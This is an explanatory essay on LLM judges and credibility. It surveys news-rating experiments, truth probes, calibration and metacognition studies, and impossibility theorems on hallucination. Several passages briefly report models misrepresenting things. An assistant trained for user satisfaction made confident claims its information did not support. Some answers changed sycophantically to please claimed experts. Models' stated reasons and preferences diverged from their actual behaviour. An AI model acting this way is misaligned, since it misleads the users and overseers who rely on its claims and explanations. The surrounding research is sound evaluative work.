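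Then some students begin to use a program that invents well-formed references. On their essays, Anna is still right 95% of the time, while Ben is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. If these essays make up one in twenty of the total, Ben's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 93%, and the school may never notice. If they make up half, it falls to 72.5%. Ben uses the same method throughout, and the number of mistakes he makes depends on how often references that look right are wrong.

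Ben's situation is a concern for judge models because they often grade the output of other language models, and post-training can teach those models to produce answers that look right. Liang and colleagues' shop experiment had equal numbers of cases in which the assistant's information confirmed that an item had a feature, ruled it out or left it open. By a rough calculation, that information supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that the item had the feature before it was trained for user satisfaction, but only about 39% afterwards. A judge that took a confident claim as a sign of truth would have done reasonably well with the first version of the assistant, but would have been wrong to trust most of the second version's claims.

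## The news-credibility experiment and what it shows

Quattrociocchi's group has also run experiments to test whether language models judge news outlets as Ben does, by what reliable ones tend to look like. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings with those of professional raters, and then compared a model with ordinary people. The study appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and introduced the word "epistemia".

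### Six models and 2,286 news sites

The main reference labels came from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. Loru and colleagues began with 7,715 English-language sites, downloaded the homepages they could reach and stripped out the code and menus. They kept the 2,286 sites that had enough text and that every model rated in the requested format. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

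The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and older Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each received one homepage at a time, at temperature 0, without examples or a definition of "reliable". For each page, the model had to return a verdict (reliable or unreliable), a political orientation and some keywords. The prompt in an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), also included the instruction to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage".

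All six models matched NewsGuard's ratings on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, or about 400 sites each.

Wrongly flagging reliable sites would matter more outside the experiment, where unreliable sites may make up less than half of the total. Suppose that 100 sites out of 1,000 are unreliable, and a judge flags 95 of them but also flags a third of the 900 reliable sites. About three quarters of the 395 flagged sites would then be reliable.

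For 916 of the sites, Loru and colleagues also had ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts outlets into low, medium and high credibility. The models' accuracy on the low and high groups was often above 90%. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium group unreliable, while Gemini split it more evenly between reliable and unreliable. Neither of the two permitted answers is really correct for a medium site, so the results for that group mostly reflect how cautious each model was.

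All the models also misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. NewsGuard had rated these right-leaning outlets reliable, so a left-wing bias at NewsGuard could not explain the difference. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so that a model mistakes legitimate conservative journalism for conspiracy sites that share some of its vocabulary. They do not think the models have partisan preferences.

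### Rating a site from its address

Loru and colleagues then gave the models only a site's web address and asked for the same verdict. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two rates. If the label of interest is "unreliable", precision is the share of flagged sites that really are unreliable, and recall is the share of unreliable sites that the judge flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

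If 100 sites are unreliable and a judge flags 120 sites, 90 of them unreliable, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. An address contains no headlines or articles to evaluate. A few names may offer clues, but otherwise a model can do well only if it learned something about the outlet in training. The results therefore suggest that the models were relying on the outlets' reputations.

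However, with "reliable" as the label of interest, a judge that called all 2,286 sites reliable would have an F1 of 0.68, from a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1. Gemini beat that baseline by 0.10 without the homepage and by 0.18 with it, while GPT-4o mini's margin rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. The homepage apparently helped Gemini but made little difference to GPT-4o mini.

These scores also make it hard to tell how much a model relies on the text of a homepage when it has one. A homepage nearly always includes the outlet's name, so the model could combine the text with its memory of the outlet. The experiment did not test the models on pages with the name removed.

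Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested memory alone on a larger scale. They gave nine models the addresses of 7,523 sites and let them decline to rate any site they did not know. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts but 0.79 with each other. The models therefore seem to share many errors, which averaging their ratings would not remove. Some mistakes were simple confusions, as when five of the nine models took aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

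The PNAS article seems to have drawn no published letter or formal reply. The nearest thing to a replication is *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), which had three openly available models rate 47 American and German outlets by name. The models' ratings had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.93 with Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings. Their correlation with the American public's ratings was much lower, at 0.36 to 0.44 for Democrats and slightly below zero for Republicans.

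The high correlations with the experts may come from memorised ratings. Two of the models occasionally cited Media Bias/Fact Check when explaining their ratings, and Neves and colleagues conclude that the expert ratings were in both models' training data. A model could cite the service without having memorised its rating of a particular outlet. But the ratings are public, and a test that uses them as reference labels cannot distinguish a good judge from a model that has memorised the answers.

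### Fifty volunteers and a chain of model calls

In the second part of the PNAS study, people and a model followed the same procedure. The 50 participants were native Italian speakers with an average age of 28 and no training in assessing sources. Each chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. They then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored the site on the chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. A session took 15 to 20 minutes, which left little more than three minutes for each site.

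Loru and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate each site through a chain of calls. The first call, given only the site's address, chose and ranked the criteria. The next two fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five separate calls each scored one criterion from 1 to 5 and explained the score, and a final call used these assessments to produce the verdict. Some sites blocked automated downloads, so the comparison covers 27 of the 37 sites that people rated.

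Gemini and people both nearly always put factual accuracy first. Gemini also ranked ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The remaining criteria were whether authors are identifiable and whether the site offers diverse perspectives.

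Judged against NewsGuard's ratings, the participants were about as likely to accept an unreliable site as a reliable one. The Gemini pipeline rejected every unreliable site but also many reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that the participants had judged reliable. It did better than the participants, but perhaps by less than it seems, since rejecting every site would also catch all the unreliable ones.

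This result is strange if, as claimed, people judge and models only simulate judgement. Loru and colleagues themselves point out that the model's priorities on ownership were closer than the participants' to those of professional fact-checkers. NewsGuard counts ownership disclosure in its ratings, so considering it would also help a judge match the labels. The participants could read the pages and think about them, but this didn't help them agree with the experts.

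The human raters were also few, young and hurried, and only about eight rated each site. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what people can do with training or more time. To compare a model's judgement with the best human judgement, researchers would need to ask professional fact-checkers to rate the same unfamiliar sites.

### From the verdicts to "simulation"

The abstract of the PNAS article says that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", but the conclusion drops the "may". Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, says flatly that models use "lexical associations, not critical reasoning". Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American extends this to claims of every kind, which a model can supposedly tell apart only "by analogy to prior linguistic patterns".

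Most of the evidence for these statements about mechanism comes from the keywords. Each model listed words that justified its verdict, words from the page that had been decisive, and words that summarised the page. For unreliable sites, the justifications included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the decisive words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable sites, the keywords included neutrality, transparency and, in some cases, "local news".

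A fact-checker who had read the pages carefully might well list the same words. The prompt in the earlier version also asked for the rating first and the keywords last, so if a model followed that order, the keywords cannot have contributed to its rating. The summary words were similar for reliable and unreliable sites, which suggests that the models were doing more than sorting sites by topic.

Other research gives direct grounds for distrusting what models report about their own preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which sources they preferred, then had them choose between items with the same content but different sources. The two rankings often differed. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between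 stories.

Factual accuracy was the first choice of both the participants and the model, but Loru and colleagues explain the two choices differently. They suggest that people chose it through comprehension and analysis, and the model because of learned word associations. The experiment measured neither process. If the participants did analyse accuracy carefully, it is odd that their verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's.

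Experiments on models' internal states give better evidence about mechanism. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models pictures of news articles and asked whether each came from a credible source. Changing only the name at the top moved one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from odds of roughly 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for the *New York Times* to about 100 to 1 against "yes" for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. When Liao and Cao copied the model's internal state from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, the answer changed too, but only if they copied from about the nineteenth layer onwards. The model's internal signal of an outlet's reputation therefore helps to cause its answer.

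This confirms what the address-only test suggested, but using a reputation is not in itself a failure of judgement. A librarian asked whether Reuters is reliable would start from its reputation, not its homepage. Reputation summarises years of other people's checking, and for a single article on an ordinary topic it may be the best evidence available. Liao and Cao call the signal mostly warranted, with local errors such as too much trust in the *Daily Mail*.

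A stronger criticism of the models in the PNAS study is that they may not have followed the researchers' instruction to use only the page. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

The models' age also limits the conclusions. Later models have replaced all seven that Loru and colleagues used, and GPT-4o mini and the Gemini Flash models were cheap versions even when they were new. The models also had to give a verdict before any explanation, so the first experiment measured something like a snap judgement.

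### Judging without a reputation

If the models could only recall reputations, they should fail on outlets missing from their training data. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested this with a system built around Llama 3.3 70B. The system received articles without the outlet's name. For each one, the model compared the claims with evidence from a Google search and checked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A simple decision tree then turned the results into a rating of low, medium or high credibility, giving more weight to recent articles.

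The test used 60 outlets whose articles had all appeared after the model's release, and half of the outlets were also new. Llama could not identify the outlets from the article texts alone. The system rated 55 of the 60 correctly, an accuracy of 0.92. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5, rating the same outlets from memory, had an accuracy of 0.56.

Reading the articles did not help GPT-5.5 much when the researchers simply asked it for a rating. On the full set of 300 outlets, with up to five articles from each, it scored 0.59, against 0.88 for the system. Part of the gap is probably because the decision tree had used other outlets to learn where Media Bias/Fact Check sets the boundaries between ratings. The web searches may also have found fact-checks of the same stories. Even so, the result is good evidence that a language model can contribute more to a credibility rating than a remembered reputation.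 The most important input to the ratings was the share of factual articles, which the model had to determine by comparing each article with outside evidence.

This system required the model to carry out the checks, but a model that is free to choose may skip them. In the earlier version of their study, Loru and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT agents a web search tool and asked them to rate 71 outlets. The agents reported searching the web for only 20 to 23% of the outlets, though the prompt had described search partly as a fallback.

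*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap between models' ability to spot errors and their use of that ability. Six models could usually identify the specific flaw in an impossible statistic when asked to review it by itself. But when they had to decide which of several sources to believe, adding an impossible statistic to a source's claim increased their preference for that source almost as much as adding a valid one.

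Reputation can also outweigh evidence that a model has in front of it. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had twelve models search for items such as products and hotels that met a list of requirements. The models chose an item that met one requirement fewer than the best item about two thirds of the time when the worse item came from a source they preferred and the better one from a source they disfavoured. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item. Hiding the source or supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference.

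So the PNAS data do not establish the strong claim that models only simulate judgement. But the address-only result shows that a model can match expert ratings of known outlets fairly well without examining them, so agreement on those outlets is poor evidence of how it will rate a new site, or an old one that has changed hands. The errors on conservative outlets are a similar reason for caution, because they occur where a site's vocabulary is a poor guide to its reliability.

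## Whether models can tell truth from plausibility and know when they are unsure

The news experiments recorded only models' answers, so they can't settle two of the critics' claims about what information the models had when they answered. The first is that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. The second is that a model has no metacognition, the ability to monitor its own knowledge. Researchers have tested the first mainly by reading models' internal states, and the second mainly by comparing models' confidence with their results.

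### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every token, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and a truth probe uses them to predict whether the statement the model has just read is true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an influential early study, *The Geometry of Truth*, on Meta's Llama 2 models. They wrote simple statements they knew to be true or false, for example that a city is in a certain country, that a Spanish word has a certain meaning, or that one number is larger than another. They fed each statement to the model and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model appears to gather information about the whole sentence.

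The next step was to fit a classifier. The simplest one they used takes the average activations for the true statements, μ⁺, and for the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The result is a direction θ in activation space. The probe classifies a new statement by measuring how far the statement's activations lie along θ, and labels it "true" if the value is high.

A probe that works on one topic may only have learned something about that topic, so Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on others. Probes fitted to statements about numbers classified statements about Spanish translations with 97% accuracy in both of the larger models (13 billion and 70 billion parameters). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this. On statements that one number is larger than another, a classifier that saw only the words and letters reached 99%, so wording alone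 could explain a high probe score there. But when Garg fitted such a classifier to the number statements and tested it on the Spanish translations, it got 49%, no better than chance.

The probe might still be measuring how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model's most probable country was France, which makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was −0.89. Probes fitted to plain and negated statements about cities still classified these translation statements with 96% and 99% accuracy in the two models. A probe fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like this one. The activations in these models therefore carried information about truth, even where true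 statements tended to be less probable than false ones.

The last step is to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third without a label. If the third was false, they added θ to its activations. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. When θ came from the city statements, the effect was 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the larger one. Subtracting θ from the activations of true statements had effects of 0.97 and 0.95.

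Oddly, the direction that separates likely from unlikely text was a poor classifier of truth, but adding it still had effects of about 0.7. So a large change in behaviour is not enough to prove that a direction represents truth.

Training on text alone can produce such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

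### Where the probes fail

In the 2023 study, a probe fitted only to "larger than" statements correctly classified only 7% of the "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. A score so far below chance means the probe had learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller", perhaps whether the bigger number comes first.

More recent studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were fitted to and transferred well to the other four.

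The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model had changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise proposed a different one. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the information was there, but a researcher without sycophantic examples would have missed it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has several truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

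Probes can use a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones, but how well they do so depends too much on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, in an unusual word order, or in French or Spanish. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on one set of original statements, and the scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary training text. The researchers fitted new probes to each rewritten version, so the true and false statements themselves had become harder to separate, and the drop was not just a failure of old probes to transfer.

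Truth is harder still for probes to detect when checking a statement takes several steps. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes almost perfectly separated true from false statements about where one city is. They also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe fitted to similar statements with two cities scored 0.57 on these. One fitted to the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations still carried some information about truth, but in a different form. For arithmetic, probes worked on statements with one operation but did poorly on those with three.

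These models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers read their activations without letting them write out any steps first. A judge model can usually write out steps before giving a verdict, so the result applies mainly to verdicts given immediately.

### Familiar names and familiar falsehoods

The best evidence for the critics comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

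A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer "Chicago", because his name and the city's often occur together. The same association would produce a correct answer to a different question about Obama. Cheang and colleagues make this kind of mistake themselves when they give "Chicago" as the correct completion for where Obama studied. He taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

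To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts, and 1,406 of those errors (16%) were association-driven.

Standard detection methods separated association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Similarly, after being trained to decline, the model refused 82% of the prompts where it had no real association to draw on, but only 33% of those where a familiar association had misled it.

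Part of this overlap is built into the method, since the sorting picks out the errors that most resemble correct recall in one respect. But Cheang and colleagues also found the resemblance in measures they had not used for sorting. For example, activations at the subject's name were about as large for association-driven errors as for correct answers, and up to 5% smaller for the other errors.

Models have an internal signal for whether a subject is familiar, which helps catch invented facts about obscure people but is much less useful for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, association-driven errors made up 14% of all answers and 29% of the wrong ones. These experiments concern a model's own answers, but a judge model relying on the same signal would have the same weakness. It might question a reference to an unknown court ruling and accept a wrong date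 for a famous one.

### Information a model has and information it uses

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by shifting activations along truth directions while the model answered factual questions. The directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. The general direction, which worked best across all kinds of statement, lowered them by about 7%. These effects are far smaller than the ones Marks and Tegmark found when they asked the model to label statements as true or false. A truth direction may matter more when a model is judging a statement than when it is answering a question.

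Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct also changed the direction the probe identified. With such an instruction, probes fitted to simple arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. This is encouraging for judge models, because judging prompts always contain such an instruction.

Probes are much worse at detecting whether a model's own free-form answer is right. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, worried that earlier probes had relied on clues such as the length of an answer, so they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so length alone could not help.

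After training on one set of trivia questions, these probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on a second set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on a third, which asked about obscure subjects. The control is weaker than Bhandari and colleagues suggest, because their probes could combine the added word with the answer's length. If short answers are more often correct, a probe could guess well from the combination of a short answer and the word "True". Their models were also small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

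Two other studies compared internal states with information available without looking inside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to signals from the output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

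A small gain can mean that there is little to find, or that the output already reveals most of what there is. Only the first explanation would support the critics.

Models represent true and false statements differently, at least for simple facts. The difference is large, it cannot be explained by wording or by the probability of the text, and changing it changes the model's verdict. The critics' best reply is that probes have found only a correlate of truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their statements, because they chose uncontroversial facts, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity accounts for much of the signal in other settings. Against this, Haller and colleagues' probes scored well above chance on questions that invite popular misconceptions. But people have written a lot about why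 those misconceptions are wrong, so a model could have learned the corrections from text too.

The remaining, weaker claim is that no one has found a general internal measure of truth that stays accurate when the wording is unfamiliar, when the answer takes several steps of inference, and when a falsehood is familiar. These are the cases where a judge most needs such a measure. Most of the evidence comes from open models of modest size, because outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models.

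### Calibration and sensitivity

A model with poor internal information about truth could still be a useful judge if it could tell which of its verdicts were doubtful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration, how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, from sensitivity, whether confidence is higher for right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose a judge gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 65 are right. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too high. Reading every "80%" as "65%" makes the judge perfectly calibrated. But it still has no sensitivity, because it gives every answer the same confidence, so nobody can use that confidence to tell which answers to check.

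Suppose a second judge also gets 65 of 100 answers right. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70%, and only 11 are right. Its average confidence is 82%, which is 17 points too high, so its calibration is slightly worse than the first judge's. But if it withholds the 40 less confident answers, 90% of the rest are right.

In early tests, large models gave well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions. Post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse, possibly because the reward models used in such training tend to score confident answers higher. When asked to state their confidence in words or numbers, models usually overstate it.

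According to *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models' stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with their accuracy before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them to predict their own accuracy substantially strengthened the correlation in all ten models and on all five datasets, although the improvement could come partly from superficial clues that would fail on new kinds of question.

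### How good the monitoring is

Liu, Gani and colleagues surveyed this research in *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026). They found real self-monitoring in some settings, but concluded that models "are not yet capable of robust metacognition".

The M-ratio, which psychologists developed for people, compares how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones with how well it could, given how good they are at the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some has been lost. Ratios were about 0.62 to 0.92 in one study, where models stated their confidence as a number, and about 0.85 to 1.05 in another, where confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models lose information when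 they state their confidence.

The way researchers ask for the number causes some of this loss. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Someone who used a judge model's confidence to decide which grades to check would therefore get different results depending on the scale in the prompt.

Other findings in the survey are mixed:

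| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | Some commercial models' confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than people's did, but such tests often had fewer than 50 items. |
| Predicting success at a task | Leading models did better than chance but did not improve as they became familiar with the task. |
| Reviewing past performance | Models struggled to adjust their confidence after doing badly, which people could do. |
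| Debating an opponent | Models became more certain as the debate went on, and both sides could be highly confident of winning, although only one could win. |
| Manipulating digits | Longer reasoning made answers more accurate but made it harder for the model to assess them. |

Liu and colleagues also report early evidence that how well a model monitors itself depends on the domain. Post-training slightly lowered the M-ratio of one Llama 3 model, and the drop was larger for science than for history or the arts. A test of a judge's confidence on history essays may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable its confidence is on physics answers.

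Some of what looks like self-monitoring may be general knowledge about which questions are hard, rather than knowledge of the model's own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared several models' confidence with each other's results. It found that a model's estimate of difficulty predicted other models' results about as well as it predicted the model's own.

Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined internal states early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Across different questions, these states added little to predictions of correctness based on difficulty and other simple signals. But they could distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, where the difficulty is identical.

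An estimate of difficulty is still useful for a judge model because it can help identify hard cases to send to a person. But it won't reveal a weakness specific to that judge, such as a preference for its own writing style.

### Introspection and stated reasons

Introspection is a stronger ability than calibrated confidence because it requires a model to report on its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this ability. Researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, injected a concept in some trials but not in others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

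In one trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the injected concept was text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept, and then identified it. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), did not pass a model that mentioned the planted word but denied noticing a thought.

Models succeed at this only some of the time, and Liu and colleagues call the ability fragile. They also describe experiments in which models learned from examples to report, and sometimes control, activity along particular directions in their own activations, but only for a small part of their internal activity.

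These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but they don't show that a judge model can explain an ordinary verdict. Reporting a planted concept is more like detecting a single strong signal, while explaining why answer A seemed better than answer B requires access to the many small influences that produced the choice.

Direct evidence on whether models state their reasons accurately is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Cash and Oppenheimer compared how much weight models said they gave to different factors with how much those factors affected their decisions. GPT-5 was about as accurate as people, while the older GPT-4o was not. People are often wrong about why they chose something, so matching them is a modest standard, but the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is evidence against a permanent barrier to accurate self-reports. Other work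 in the survey found that a model's written reasoning often diverged from its final answer when the model was bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. A student appealing a low grade may rebut every stated reason without addressing the real one. An explanation can still be useful if someone can check it independently. If a judge points to a mistake in line 4 of a proof, a reader can check whether the mistake is there without knowing how the judge came to mention it.

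Language models do have some metacognition, at least if the term means monitoring that can be measured by its results. Their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, training can improve it, and some models can report on planted internal states. But this monitoring is unreliable, varies between subjects and often isn't reflected in what a model writes. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors were right that "I'm not sure" can be mere text. Whether it is depends on the model, the task and how the question is put, so anyone relying on a judge's doubts has to test them on the kind of material it will grade.

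## What "fundamental" means, and what the impossibility theorems prove

Experiments on existing models can't show that later ones will have the same weaknesses, but a mathematical proof might. Several theorems published since 2023 show that language models must make errors of some kind, and journalists and researchers have cited them as evidence that unreliable output is a fundamental limit. Each theorem rules out a different kind of improvement, however, so "fundamental" means something different in each case.

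| Limit on | What the proof takes as fixed | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any computer | The answers come from some computation, and the model has to answer | Abstaining, or outside information about the answers |
| A fixed-depth transformer that answers at once | The number of layers, with no written-out steps | Writing out steps |
| A learner with a certain training signal | A reward for matching text, or for guessing in exams | A different reward |
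| Evaluation with few reference labels | The judge's accuracy compared with that of the model it evaluates | More labels, or a better judge |

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as any program that takes a string of text and always returns another. It assumes that every possible question has exactly one correct answer. The model can train on as many examples as its developers like. By the paper's definition, the model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of training.

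The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. List every model in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list every possible question. Then construct the ground truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. With three judge models and verdicts of pass or fail, the result might look like this:

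| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | pass | fail | pass |
| Model 1 | fail | fail | pass |
| Model 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Ground truth | fail | pass | fail |

Every model on the list is wrong on the question that shares its number. A larger model doesn't help, because it is already on the list. The list can include every polynomial-time program, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in that class.

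In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Model 20 is then wrong on every question from number 20 onwards. This construction needs an unlimited supply of possible answers, so it doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts. A judge and a second judge that always gives the opposite verdict can't both be wrong about the same item. If each model appeared infinitely often in the list, every pass-or-fail judge would be wrong infinitely often, but they couldn't all be wrong on nearly every item.

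The proof uses no facts about neural networks, so it also applies to a pocket calculator and to any person or committee whose verdicts a computer could in principle reproduce. Its ground truth is constructed solely to contradict the models on the list, and there is no reason to think that the right grades for essays or proofs are like that. Some judging tasks even have a perfect judge, since a program can check a formal proof against fixed rules.

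A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose question 0 comes up half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onwards then makes a mistake less than once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of error can be made as low as anyone likes, even where the diagonal argument holds. But their theorem does not assume any pattern in the correct answers, so in the worst case a learner would have to see in training nearly every question it was likely to meet.

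*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a model could avoid many of these supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model may decline any number of questions, but reply that if it answers even one question outside its training data, there is a possible ground truth that makes that answer wrong.

They also exempt models that use outside knowledge, such as a database, because it gives them information about the ground truth that their training examples lacked. The theorem therefore doesn't support the critics' premise that retrieval and tools change nothing. But the exemption is limited, because a model with a calculator is still a program, and someone could construct a ground truth that contradicts their combined output.

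The diagonal argument therefore rules out a judge that always answers and would be right in every possible world, but nobody needs such a judge. A school, for example, needs one that is right about the essays its students write, and the theorem doesn't show how often a judge model would get those wrong.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through the same fixed number of layers. The fixed number limits what a model can work out before it produces its next token. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through the layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0, if the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve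 if its components can count and compare.

In each layer, every position in the text collects a weighted sum of information from the others. A circuit can compute this sum in a few levels, so a model with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit with a fixed number of levels. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The fixed depth is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

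Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Working out the final order seems to require following the swaps one by one. If TC0 is smaller than the neighbouring class NC1, as complexity theorists generally believe, then no fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length.

Writing out steps changes the result, because a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, and each new pass then only has to read the latest order and apply one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a second paper that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, and don't guarantee that training will find that setting.

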